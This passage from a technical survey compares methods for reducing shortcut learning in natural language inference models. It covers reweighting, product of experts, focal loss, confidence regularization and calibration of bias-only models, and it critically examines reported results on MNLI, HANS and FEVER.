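A larger γ, about 4.4, would balance the three labels here, but the balancing value for "nobody" is 1.28. A real dataset contains cues of many strengths, so no single γ suits all of them.

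Clark and colleagues conclude from the Excluder result that reweighting in general needs at least a small number of examples without the bias. If all 20 "nobody" hypotheses were contradictions, contradiction would hold 100% of their weight under any weighting. PoE has the same limitation. Exceptions also help little if they all share another cue. About half of the MNLI examples that break the overlap rule also fit a negation cue, so raising their weight strengthens the incentive to learn that cue.

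### Results on the hard splits

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested DFL and PoE on the hard splits of SNLI and MNLI, using a bias-only model that sees the hypothesis. They also adapted the method from *RUBi (2019)* to text. The original method gained 5.94 points over the previous best result on VQA-CP by adding a branch that sees only the question. During training, the text version multiplies each of the main model's logits by the sigmoid of the bias-only model's logit for the same label.

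That formula's effect changes when the same constant is added to all of the main model's logits, which would make no difference to an ordinary softmax. Suppose the bias-only logits are 0, 0 and 2.89, which correspond to the usual probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The multipliers are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95, and they also scale the gradient. While the main model's logits are still near zero, the gradient on the correct label's logit has size 0.63 in A, where the bias-only model is right, and 0.33 in B, where it is wrong, which is the reverse of what debiasing needs. If the main model's logits are all 4, the sizes are 0.24 in A and 0.44 in B.

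Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ordinary held-out data, followed by accuracy on the hard split. InferSent is a recurrent network from before BERT that encodes the two sentences separately. The MNLI figures are for the "mismatched" development data, whose texts come from different sources than the training set.

| Training method | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, InferSent | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, InferSent |
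|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5 / 80.5 | 84.2 / 68.9 | 84.5 / 77.6 | 70.0 / 56.5 |
| RUBi | 90.7 / 80.6 | 83.9 / 69.6 | 85.2 / 78.6 | 70.5 / 58.1 |
| DFL, γ = 2 | 89.6 / 83.0 | 73.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 78.9 | 61.1 / 59.1 |
| PoE | 90.1 / 82.2 | 80.4 / 73.7 | 84.9 / 79.2 | 65.9 / 59.1 |

For BERT, the gains on the hard splits were modest, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most a point. PoE also improved hard-split accuracy on MNLI's hidden test set, from 75.8% to 76.8%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 83.5%. RUBi did not improve BERT's accuracy on SNLI-hard but raised it by about a point on MNLI-hard.

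DFL's tradeoff is much worse with InferSent. On SNLI, it lost 10.7 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 4.1 on the hard split, while PoE lost 3.9 and gained 4.8. This is consistent with the gradient calculation, since a weaker model is more likely to get bias-aligned examples wrong when it can't use the cue, and DFL gives it almost no signal to correct them. The researchers also varied γ for InferSent on SNLI and found that, over a wide range, a larger value lowers ordinary accuracy and raises hard-split accuracy.

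These hard-split figures have no measure of spread, and the gap between DFL and PoE for BERT on MNLI is only 0.3 points. Predicting against the cue also raises hard-split scores, and DFL with γ = 2 encourages this when the cue is strong, so some of its gain may be over-correction.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found smaller effects and the opposite order, with reweighting ahead of PoE. They trained BERT on MNLI with a hypothesis-only RoBERTa as the bias-only model, and divided each batch's loss by the sum of its weights to keep the loss on its usual scale. Accuracy on SNLI's hard split was 72.2% with ordinary training, 72.6% with the weight 1 − b_y and 71.8% with PoE. On a hard subset of MNLI that breaks common word patterns, the figures were 73.9%, 74.7% and 73.0%. Across the two studies,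 neither method is reliably better at reducing BERT's reliance on hypothesis cues.

### Focal loss without a bias-only model

In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) tested whether DFL needs its bias-only model. They trained BERT and InferSent with plain focal loss, using six values of γ and five runs per setting. The table gives their results for BERT trained on MNLI.

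| γ | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 83.8 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 56.2 |

Plain focal loss lowered accuracy on the hard split, whereas DFL raised it. The same pattern appeared with BERT on SNLI, where plain focal loss at γ = 2 reduced hard-split accuracy from 79.7% to 79.0%. The bias-only model therefore seems essential to DFL's gains on hypothesis cues, and focusing on examples the main model finds difficult is not a substitute for it.

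The gain on HANS is less convincing than it looks. The researchers stopped each run when its loss on held-out data was lowest, which they think left the models undertrained. Without early stopping, ordinary training reached 64.8% on HANS, and the best focal loss setting reached 65.2%. At high γ, the models were also less confident, and some switched their default answer. For example, InferSent trained on MNLI with γ = 10 classified nearly every HANS pair with reordered words as non-entailment.

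They also added 1,000 HANS examples to the MNLI training data. BERT then scored 94.2% on HANS with ordinary training but only 67.6% with focal loss at γ = 5, so focal loss made it harder for the model to learn from directly relevant examples. The InferSent results on SNLI should be treated with caution because the model scored higher on the hard split (84.8%) than on the full test set (83.8%), the opposite of what Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found.

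### Confusing names

Researchers use other names loosely besides "product of experts" (PoE). Liu and colleagues describe both reweighting and PoE as "mixture of experts", a term that normally means averaging several models' predictions. Rajič and colleagues call debiased focal loss "unbiased focal loss". Readers can reliably tell the methods apart by where the bias-only probabilities enter the formula, since PoE puts them inside the softmax and reweighting uses them to multiply the loss from outside.

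The April 2026 preprint by Mathew uses the name "product of experts" for a form of reweighting, and it also has unreliable numbers. It gives the accuracy of its hypothesis-only model as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. It reports weights of 2.74 and 0.27 for examples with confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, a ratio of about 10, but its formula gives a ratio of 3.7. One figure shows the effect of the exponent, but its caption describes the ablation as "simulated", so the figure is not evidence that the preprint's choice of 1.5 is the best setting.

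## Confidence regularization

Product of experts (PoE), learned-mixin and reweighting all limit what the main model can learn from bias-aligned examples. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, argue that this effectively shrinks the training set and lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Their method, confidence regularization, keeps every example in training at full weight. It trains the main model to be less confident in an answer that the bias alone would give.

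### The method step by step

The method builds on knowledge distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the output probabilities of another, the teacher, instead of on the correct labels. Developers usually use distillation to compress a large model into a small one. Probabilities carry more information than a single label. If the teacher gives entailment 0.60 and neutral 0.38, the student can learn that the example is borderline. Distillation between models with the same architecture is called self-distillation, and it often improves accuracy by itself.

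Utama and colleagues add a step between the teacher and the student:

1. Train the teacher, a BERT classifier, on the full training set in the ordinary way, and record its probabilities t for every training example.
2. Train a bias-only model, and record the probability it gives to the correct label of each example. This is the bias weight β, the same number as b_y in the previous sections.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to add up to one:

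$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

4. Train a fresh copy of BERT, the main model, using s as the target in place of the correct label. The loss is −Σ s_k log p_k, where p is the main model's distribution.

The teacher's probabilities stay the same when β is 0, become flatter as β increases, and are equal for every label when β is 1. This scaling has the same effect as multiplying the teacher's logits by 1 − β.

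The table applies this to the two "nobody" examples, assuming the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 in both. Probabilities are listed in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

| Example | Teacher | β | Exponent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (contradiction, bias-aligned) | 0.04, 0.06, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.40 |
| **B** (entailment, bias-conflicting) | 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.05, 0.07 |

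The developer computes the targets once, before the main model starts training, and has no setting to tune. The method requires one extra full training run for the teacher.

Label smoothing is an older technique that also softens the targets, but it treats all examples alike. With three labels and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct label's target is 0.93 and the other two get 0.03 each, in both A and B. This discourages overconfidence but does little to stop the model from relying on a cue. Of the 20 "nobody" hypotheses used earlier, 18 are contradictions, so a model given only "nobody" would learn to give contradiction a probability of 0.84. With confidence regularization, it would learn to give contradiction 0.37, close to the one third that the label should get when the cue is useless.

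### What the main model learns

The gradient on each logit is p_k − s_k, the main model's probability minus the target. The table shows how strongly training pushes up the logit of the correct label. A negative number in the table means training pushes that logit down.

| Example and main model | Ordinary | PoE | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, uniform | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| A, 0.90 on contradiction (right) | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
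| A, 0.90 on entailment (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| B, uniform | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| B, 0.90 on entailment (right) | 0.10 | 0.51 | −0.01 |

The second row shows an effect unique to confidence regularization, which pushes the correct label down whenever the main model gives it a higher probability than the target does. PoE and reweighting may nearly stop pushing the correct label up, but they never push it down. Confidence regularization should lose little accuracy on ordinary data because, as the third row shows, a main model that gets a bias-aligned example wrong still receives a substantial correction.

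Unlike reweighting and PoE, confidence regularization can also weaken a cue that has no exceptions. If all 20 "nobody" hypotheses were contradictions, β would be close to 1 and the targets close to uniform, so the main model would learn not to draw a conclusion from "nobody", but it would learn little else from those 20 examples.

Unless β is exactly 1, the power preserves the order of the labels, so the target has the same top answer as the teacher. A main model that matched its targets perfectly would therefore give the teacher's answer on every training example. Any gain on a challenge set has to come from how the main model generalizes to new examples.

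On the "nobody" example with a vague premise, a main model trained with confidence regularization can still give the answer that the cue suggests. If the teacher has learned the training distribution exactly, the best solution gives contradiction 0.46, entailment 0.28 and neutral 0.26, which is much less confident than the teacher but still favors contradiction. The best solution under PoE recovers the unbiased probabilities, 0.50 for entailment and 0.25 for each other label.

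The other weakness is that the correct label affects the target only through β. If the teacher had relied on the cue in B and given contradiction a probability of 0.80, the target would still give it 0.78, and the main model would learn nearly the same mistake. The method therefore depends on the teacher having fitted the bias-conflicting training examples, which a fine-tuned BERT probably does for most of them.

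### How much of the gain needs the bias-only model?

Utama and colleagues found that confidence regularization did as well as PoE on HANS without lowering accuracy on ordinary MNLI data. They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. The HANS results are more informative, since MNLI accuracy hardly changed.

| Training method for BERT | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
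| Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Self-distillation without flattening | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Reweighting without distillation | 84.7% | 65.3% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 69.1% |

Self-distillation, which doesn't use the bias-only model, accounts for 3.3 of the 8.0 points gained on HANS, so about 40% of the gain required no knowledge of the bias. The remaining 4.7 points came from the flattening.

The reweighting row still uses the bias-only model, because its weights depend on β. It weights each example's ordinary loss by the probability that the flattened target gives to the correct label, which is 0.40 for A and 0.89 for B. These weights are mild. On the 20 "nobody" hypotheses, examples labeled contradiction would keep 80% of the total weight, compared with 49% under the weight 1 − b_y. The 4.2-point gain is a little surprising for such mild weights, and some of it may come from the teacher's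 confidence rather than from β. The standard deviation on HANS was about 1 point over five runs for both ordinary training and the full method, but the two partial versions have no reported spread, so the difference between them may be noise.

The ablation lacks one control, which is to flatten the targets by the same amounts but on randomly chosen examples. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ran this control on a close relative of the method. Their version, LTGR, uses the same flattening formula but replaces β with a "shortcut degree" that needs no bias-only model. The degree combines two measurements:

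- **Dependence on label-revealing words.** Du and colleagues estimate how much each word contributed to the teacher's prediction. They then check whether either of the top two words is among the 5% most strongly associated with a label in the training set.
- **Early learning.** They compare these word contributions after the first epoch with those at the end of training. If the label and the contributions are much the same, the model probably learned the example from a shortcut, because models tend to pick up shortcuts first.

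LTGR also keeps the correct label in the loss, weighting it 0.2 and the flattened target 0.8. If example A had a shortcut degree of 0.90, the combined target for contradiction would be about 0.52.

For the control, Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut degrees among the training examples. The results are averages of three runs of BERT with a recurrent layer on top. This model did worse on HANS than plain BERT.

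| Training method | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 75.4% | 52.2% |
| LTGR, shuffled degrees | 84.2% | 73.7% | 55.3% |
| LTGR | 84.4% | 77.1% | 58.0% |

LTGR with shuffled degrees kept about half of the gain on HANS but did worse than ordinary training on the hard split. So flattening the right examples matters, and the hard split shows this more clearly than HANS. HANS scores seem to rise with almost any training method that makes BERT less confident, as they did with plain focal loss. A gain of three or four points on HANS alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a particular bias.

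Du and colleagues also tested a planted cue that no training example contradicted. They added an unusual quotation mark to the hypotheses of 10% of MNLI's entailment examples, then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When every test hypothesis had the mark, the ordinary model labeled all of them as entailment. The model trained with LTGR got 30.5% of the contradictions and 17.5% of the neutral examples right. This fits the argument that flattening can weaken a cue even without counterexamples, but most of the reliance on the cue remained.

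### Calibration

Because the method changes the model's confidence, Utama and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. They used expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in 100 predictions and gets 80 of them right, that group's gap is 10 points. A lower error means better calibration.

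| Training method for BERT | MNLI, same sources as training | MNLI, different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| PoE | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Confidence regularization did best on both sets. PoE and learned-mixin train the ensemble's probabilities to fit the data, so the main model may not be well calibrated on its own. On the HANS pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise but does not follow from it, the confidence-regularized model was less confident than ordinary BERT and more often right when it was confident.

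The targets are not calibrated, though. A main model that matched its target in A would have a confidence of 0.40 on a type of example it nearly always gets right. The method improves calibration on MNLI because ordinary BERT is overconfident and few MNLI examples have a high β. On a dataset where the cue predicts most labels, such as the Quora question pairs, the same flattening might make the model underconfident. The researchers did not report the calibration of self-distillation alone, so it is unknown how much the bias-only model contributes to the improvement on MNLI.

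### Getting the bias weight automatically

Later methods still changed the target or the output, but looked for other ways to decide which examples need it. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) replaced the hand-designed bias-only model with a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs. A model with so little training tends to pick up surface cues first. The probability this copy assigns to the correct label serves as β.

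With the automatic β, confidence regularization reached 67.7% on HANS, against 69.1% with the overlap features, but it transferred better to other NLI datasets. Compared with ordinary training, the version with the overlap features changed accuracy on four datasets by +1.4, +1.2, −0.5 and −0.6 points, while the version with the automatic β raised it on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Targeting one bias can evidently make a model slightly worse on other datasets, although most of these differences are small.

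### Adding the correct label back, or a fourth label

Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, address the problem of a teacher that is wrong. Their teacher has a separate branch for the shortcut, so it can make one prediction that includes the bias and one that excludes it. The student's target mixes the correct label with the prediction that excludes the bias. If L₁ is the cross-entropy of the biased prediction and L₂ that of the debiased one, the weight on the correct label is

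$$w = \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_2}$$

Suppose the biased prediction for A gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the debiased prediction gives it 0.40. Then w is 0.10 and the target for contradiction is 0.46. For B, suppose the biased prediction gives entailment 0.05 and the debiased prediction gives it 0.80. Then w is 0.93 and the target for entailment is 0.99. The student's targets are therefore soft for examples like A, where the bias helps, and nearly hard for examples like B, where it misleads.

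The weights seem to track the bias. In VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images, w was below 0.05 for 9.6% of the training examples, compared with 0.4% in the more balanced VQA v2. Niu and Zhang report that the student keeps most of the teacher's out-of-distribution accuracy and loses little or no in-distribution accuracy.

*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduces SoftLE, which adds a dummy class to the real labels. If the teacher's confidence in an example exceeds 0.9, SoftLE moves probability s from the correct label to the dummy class. The target for a contradiction becomes (0, 0, 1 − s, s). At test time the developer ignores the dummy class.

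Although this resembles flattening, the wrong labels keep a target of zero, so the correct label has all the remaining probability once the dummy class is dropped. Averaging the targets over examples that share a cue and then dropping the dummy class gives the same result as weighting each example by 1 − s. SoftLE is therefore closer to reweighting than to confidence regularization. In the comparison by its developers, the two methods scored similarly on MNLI (81.2% for SoftLE, 81.4% for reweighting) and HANS (68.1% and 68.6%), but SoftLE did better on ordinary FEVER data (87.5% and 84.6%).

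Its signal for bias is also weak. By the time the teacher starts to converge on FEVER, it is more than 90% confident on over nine tenths of the ordinary examples and about 80% of the challenge examples, so the threshold selects nearly all of them. Training on ordinary labels for the first two epochs raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 57.7% to 60.3%.

### Regularizing the output on altered inputs

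Other methods change the input and constrain the model's output for it. *FairFlow* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) trains the model to give every label the same probability when its input is incomplete or damaged. It drops one of the sentences, shuffles the words, uses only the first few layers of the network, or sets part of the network's internal representation to zero. Given "Nobody is sleeping" without a premise, the model should assign each label a probability of one third. A contrastive loss pulls such predictions towards the uniform distribution and pushes predictions for intact inputs away from it.

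Cheng and Amiri report average gains of 10.2 points on stress tests and 3.7 points when transferring to other datasets, with no loss on the original test sets. But the constraint is indirect, so a model could learn to answer uniformly only when the premise is missing and still use "nobody" on complete inputs. Each kind of damaged input also passes through its own small output network, which could learn to give uniform answers without much change to the shared encoder.

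Divergence-based regularization (DBR), by Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, compares the model's outputs with and without the suspicious words:

1. Train an ordinary BERT and find the three words in each example that contribute most to its prediction.
2. Train a small bias-only model to predict the label from those three words. The more unevenly it spreads its probability over the labels, the higher the example's shortcut degree.
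3. While training the main model, mask the three words with a probability equal to the shortcut degree.
4. Add to the ordinary loss a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of distance, between the model's predictions for the masked and the original input.

The penalty is zero when the two predictions agree. If the main model gives contradiction 0.90 on A but is uniform once "nobody" is masked, the divergence is 0.18. With the weight of 1.5 used for MNLI, this adds 0.28 to a loss of 0.11. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming less sure of the original. It can also do so by predicting contradiction from the masked sentence, which would be wrong, since "nobody" is what makes A a contradiction. Because masking can remove words that matter, Li and colleagues mask only some of the time. Masking every example gave worse results on all the test sets. On the first version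 of FEVER-Symmetric, masking every example scored 55.1%, the same as ordinary BERT, while occasional masking scored 59.2%.

The bias-only model in DBR may rely on more than bias. After training on just 2,000 examples from MNLI's training set, it reached 97.3% accuracy on examples from that set, far higher than any three words should allow. Its input is BERT's encoding of the three words, which also reflects the rest of the sentence pair. If the encoder is the one fine-tuned in the first step, it had already seen those examples, and the shortcut degree would mostly measure how well BERT had fitted an example.

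The next table compares the methods with reported results on both MNLI and HANS. Each cell gives ordinary BERT's accuracy, then the debiased model's, because the baselines differ.

| Method | Needs a description of the bias | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues, overlap features | yes | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| Utama and colleagues, automatic β | no | 84.5 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 67.7 |
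| LTGR, Du and colleagues | no | 84.2 → 84.4 | 52.2 → 58.0 |
| SoftLE | no | 84.5 → 81.2 | 62.4 → 68.1 |
| DBR, Li and colleagues | no | 84.5 → 84.5 | 62.4 → 68.6 |

Five years of variations have not improved much on the original on these two tests. Li and colleagues say that DBR beats all the other methods they compare on HANS, but in their table one method scores 68.7% and reweighting ties with DBR at 68.6%. Their figures for confidence regularization, 83.9% and 67.7%, also come from the automatic version, not the stronger one with overlap features. DBR does achieve a similar result without anyone specifying the bias. It also raised accuracy on MNLI's hard split from 77.0% to 78.8%, which is harder to attribute to lower confidence alone. All of these language experiments used models of roughly BERT's size, and Li and colleagues leave larger, prompt-based models to future research.

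## When the bias-only model is miscalibrated, too strong or one of several

Two bias-only models with the same accuracy can lead to very different main models, because the debiasing methods use their probabilities. Suppose both predict contradiction for every hypothesis with "nobody", one with a probability of 0.60 and the other with 0.99. In example A ("Nobody is sleeping", a contradiction), debiased focal loss with γ = 2 weights the example by 0.16 with the first model and 0.0001 with the second. Confidence regularization is less sensitive. Its target for contradiction in A is 0.61 with the first model and 0.34 with the second.

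### How a calibration error reaches the main model

Xiong and colleagues worked out what such errors do under PoE. Their argument combines two results from the PoE section. Under the independence assumption and with equally common labels, p(k | x) is proportional to p(k | x⁻ᵇ) p(k | xᵇ), and PoE training drives the main model towards p(k | x) divided by the bias-only model's probability bₖ. Together these give

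$$p_k \;\propto\; p(k \mid x^{-b}) \cdot \frac{p(k \mid x^b)}{b_k}$$

If the bias-only model has learned the cue's strength exactly, the fraction equals 1 for every label and has no effect. Otherwise, it distorts the main model. Weighting each example by the inverse of b has the same solution and therefore the same problem.

The "nobody" examples show the size of the distortion. The cue's true strength is 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 for each other label. Suppose example A leaves a little doubt, perhaps because the hypothesis could be about another place. Someone who knew nothing about annotators' habits would then give contradiction 0.80 and the other labels 0.10 each. The vague premise from the PoE section has unbiased probabilities of 0.50 for entailment and 0.25 for each other label.

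| | b = 0.60 (understated) | b = 0.90 (correct) | b = 0.99 (overstated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the contradiction logit from A, at the start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total push on that logit from the 20 "nobody" hypotheses, at the start | +6.0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Main model's final probability of contradiction in A | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Main model's final probability of contradiction, vague premise | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

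With the overstated probability, the main model learns to treat "nobody" as evidence against contradiction. It gets A wrong, giving entailment and neutral a probability of 0.37 each. With the understated probability, it still relies partly on the cue and answers "contradiction" for the vague premise. Xiong and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of mistake in their proof. In a "false reversal", the main model abandons an answer that both the cue and the meaning support. In a "false agreement", it keeps the cue's answer although the meaning supports a different one.

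Their first theorem covers two equally common labels. Among examples to which the bias-only model gives the same probability for a label, the calibration error is the gap between that probability and how often the label is correct. Once the gap exceeds a threshold, the main model agrees with an unbiased predictor on fewer of these examples as the gap grows.

The threshold depends on how clear-cut the task is. With b at 0.99, the distortion favors entailment over contradiction by 11 to 1, so it changes the answer only where the unbiased odds for contradiction are below 11 to 1. Where the two sentences leave no doubt about the label, a calibration error can do harm only by affecting the course of training, as in the first two rows of the table. Xiong and colleagues expect the effect to matter in language tasks because human annotators often disagree about NLI labels.

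Their second theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy. With two labels, the main model misses the best answer for the training distribution exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than it really has. For example, if contradiction is truly 95% likely for some sentence pair and the bias-only model gives it 99%, the main model predicts the other label. An overconfident bias-only model therefore lowers in-distribution accuracy, and correcting it should help on both kinds of test. Correcting an underconfident one should lower in-distribution accuracy somewhat.

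### Calibrating before debiasing

Xiong and colleagues found that the bias-only models in common use were poorly calibrated. They measured the calibration error for each label and averaged the results, which gave 9.8 points for a classifier of overlap features on MNLI, 7.1 for a claim-only model on FEVER and 3.0 for a hypothesis-only model on MNLI. The overlap classifier was overconfident and the hypothesis-only model underconfident.

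Their remedy, MoCaD, adds a calibration step between training the bias-only model and training the main model. They tried two standard calibrators. Temperature scaling divides all the bias-only model's logits by one number T, chosen to minimize cross-entropy. Lowering the overstated 0.99 to 0.90 would require a T of about 1.8. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the log-probabilities by a fitted matrix and adds a constant for each label, so it can correct errors that differ between labels. Neither calibrator needs challenge examples, since the aim is to match the cue's strength in the training data.

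Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the overlap classifier from 9.8 to 7.7, and Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 4.5. For the claim-only model, the errors were 6.2 and 1.7. The table shows the effect on BERT trained with PoE. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy followed by challenge-set accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric, claim-only | MNLI / HANS, overlap | MNLI / MNLI hard, hypothesis-only |
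|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 / 56.5 | 84.2 / 61.2 | 84.2 / 76.8 |
| PoE | 84.0 / 62.0 | 82.8 / 68.1 | 83.2 / 79.4 |
| PoE, temperature scaling | 82.0 / 63.3 | 83.9 / 69.1 | 82.9 / 79.6 |
| PoE, Dirichlet calibration | 87.1 / 65.9 | 84.1 / 70.7 | 82.7 / 79.4 |

The MNLI results fit the second theorem well. Calibrating the overconfident overlap classifier recovered nearly all of the 1.4 points that PoE had lost on ordinary data, while calibrating the underconfident hypothesis-only model lowered the score by another half a point. In a separate test, the researchers set the temperature by hand to values from 0.7 to 1.5, and in-distribution accuracy rose as the bias-only model became less confident. This is not very surprising, because a high enough temperature makes the bias-only model's predictions uniform and turns PoE back into ordinary training.

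The evidence on challenge sets is weaker than it looks in the table. Dirichlet calibration also changes which label the bias-only model ranks first, and the overlap classifier's accuracy on the training data rose from 54.8% to 69.9%, so the gains may come partly from higher accuracy rather than better calibration. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test of calibration because it doesn't change the top label, but it added only 1.0 point on HANS, where results for PoE had a standard deviation of about 3 points. Still, there were gains with all three methods, PoE, DRiFt and inverse weighting. On FEVER, label frequencies differ between the training and development sets, which the researchers say can inflate in-distribution accuracy after Dirichlet calibration.

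Calibration lowered learned-mixin's accuracy on HANS, from 65.5% to 62.7% with the Dirichlet version. The theory does not cover learned-mixin, which already rescales the bias-only model's probabilities for each example. The gains on image classification were inconsistent. PoE's accuracy on a set of difficult photographs was 31.8% without calibration, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with Dirichlet calibration. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another, which would raise the threshold in their theorem.

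The way a bias-only model is trained can also distort its confidence. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* that a softmax over all labels forces a model that becomes less sure of one label to become surer of the others. They therefore train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label.

### How strong the bias-only model should be

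A perfectly calibrated bias-only model can still be a poor one. If it reads both sentences and has learned the task itself, b equals p(k | x). Dividing p(k | x) by b then gives every label the same probability, so the main model has nothing to learn. A bias-only model too weak to detect the cue does not correct for it. The right strength lies between these extremes and may differ between cues.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by holding the main model fixed at BERT-base and varying the bias-only model from the simple classifiers of earlier work up to BERT-base itself. The smallest BERT they used, BERT-tiny, has about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT-base. For each cue, they trained the bias-only model only on examples containing that cue, then tested the main model on held-out examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. For FEVER, where no simple rule identifies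 the biased examples, they sorted examples by whether a fine-tuned BERT-base could predict the label from the claim or the evidence alone.

The table gives accuracy on these bias-conflicting examples, averaged over three runs. The simple model is a logistic regression for the MNLI cues and a small neural network for FEVER.

| Bias-only model | All hypothesis words in premise (MNLI) | Hypothesis is a subsequence (MNLI) | Negation in hypothesis (MNLI) | Claim only (FEVER) | Evidence only (FEVER) |
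|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 14.4 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| Simple model | 38.9 | 26.5 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| BERT-tiny | 45.3 | 29.5 | 77.1 | 86.9 | 96.0 |
| BERT-mini | 43.0 | 33.8 | 75.2 | 86.8 | 95.0 |
| BERT-small | 40.7 | 30.7 | 73.3 | 87.7 | 94.4 |
| BERT-medium | 36.8 | 27.1 | 72.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| BERT-base | 37.8 | 29.9 | 60.8 | 89.8 | 93.9 |

The harm from too much capacity is clearest on negation. A logistic regression captures the cue about as well as any model can, and using it gives only a tiny gain. Accuracy falls as the bias-only model grows, and with BERT-base it is 16 points lower than with no debiasing. The larger models probably solve many of the negated examples from their meaning, and PoE then treats those examples as explained by the bias. On shared words, however, BERT-tiny beat the logistic regression by more than six points, so the hand-made overlap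 features seem to miss part of what BERT learns from overlap.

The differences between neighboring sizes are mostly too small to interpret, since some results on the subsequence cue vary by more than seven points between runs. The claim-only column needs more caution, because its test set contains the examples that a BERT-base model misclassified from the claim alone, and BERT-base was then the best bias-only model. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so a bias-only model of the same kind may have an advantage there that is weak evidence of how well it works on other data.

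Stronger bias-only models also reduce accuracy on ordinary data. For the cue that all hypothesis words occur in the premise, accuracy on MNLI was 83.5% with the logistic regression and 80.0% with BERT-tiny. The researchers note that an overconfident bias-only model can have this effect, as the second theorem predicts.

They then combined the best bias-only model for each cue. Trained on MNLI, the resulting PoE model reached 70.6% on HANS, compared with 67.1% for PoE with the logistic regression and 63.1% for ordinary training. Choosing the capacity carefully thus brought PoE level with confidence regularization on HANS (70.5%), but PoE was less accurate on ordinary MNLI data (81.5% against 84.7%).

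On FEVER, the combination raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 58.3% to 69.1% and ordinary accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%. Removing a cue that still works on the ordinary test set should not raise accuracy there by seven points. The difference in label frequencies that Xiong and colleagues point out is a more likely explanation, because PoE also removes the main model's preference for labels that are common in training.

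### Combining several known biases

MNLI contains both hypothesis cues and word overlap, so a developer may want to train against both. PoE extends naturally to K bias-only models, by multiplying all their probabilities with the main model's:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\Big(\log p + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log b^{j}\Big)$$

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used this joint PoE and a version of debiased focal loss that averages the bias-only models' logits before computing the weight. The product is overconfident when the models detect the same cue, and the average is underconfident when only one model detects it. If two bias-only models both detect "nobody" and each assigns contradiction a probability of 0.90, their product is 0.994 because it counts the cue twice, while the average stays at 0.90. If only one model detects the cue and the other is uniform, the product is correctly 0.90, but the average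 drops to 0.68, and the focal loss weight on example A rises from 0.01 to 0.10.

The product is correct only if the cues are independent given the label. A single bias-only model given all the cues could learn how they depend on one another and so avoid double counting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues decided against this because they did not want the model to learn relations between the biased features.

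The table below gives their results for BERT, with accuracy on MNLI's hard split followed by accuracy on HANS in each cell. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed between 84.3% and 84.9% in all of these settings.

| Bias-only models | PoE | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.6 / 61.9 | 77.6 / 61.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.2 / 60.4 | 78.9 / 60.6 |
| Overlap features | 77.9 / 66.3 | 77.7 / 69.3 |
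| Both | 78.6 / 68.0 | 78.4 / 69.1 |

Training against both biases kept most of the gain on the hard split and all or nearly all of the gain on HANS. The small drop on HANS after training against hypothesis cues alone could be chance, because the four runs of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

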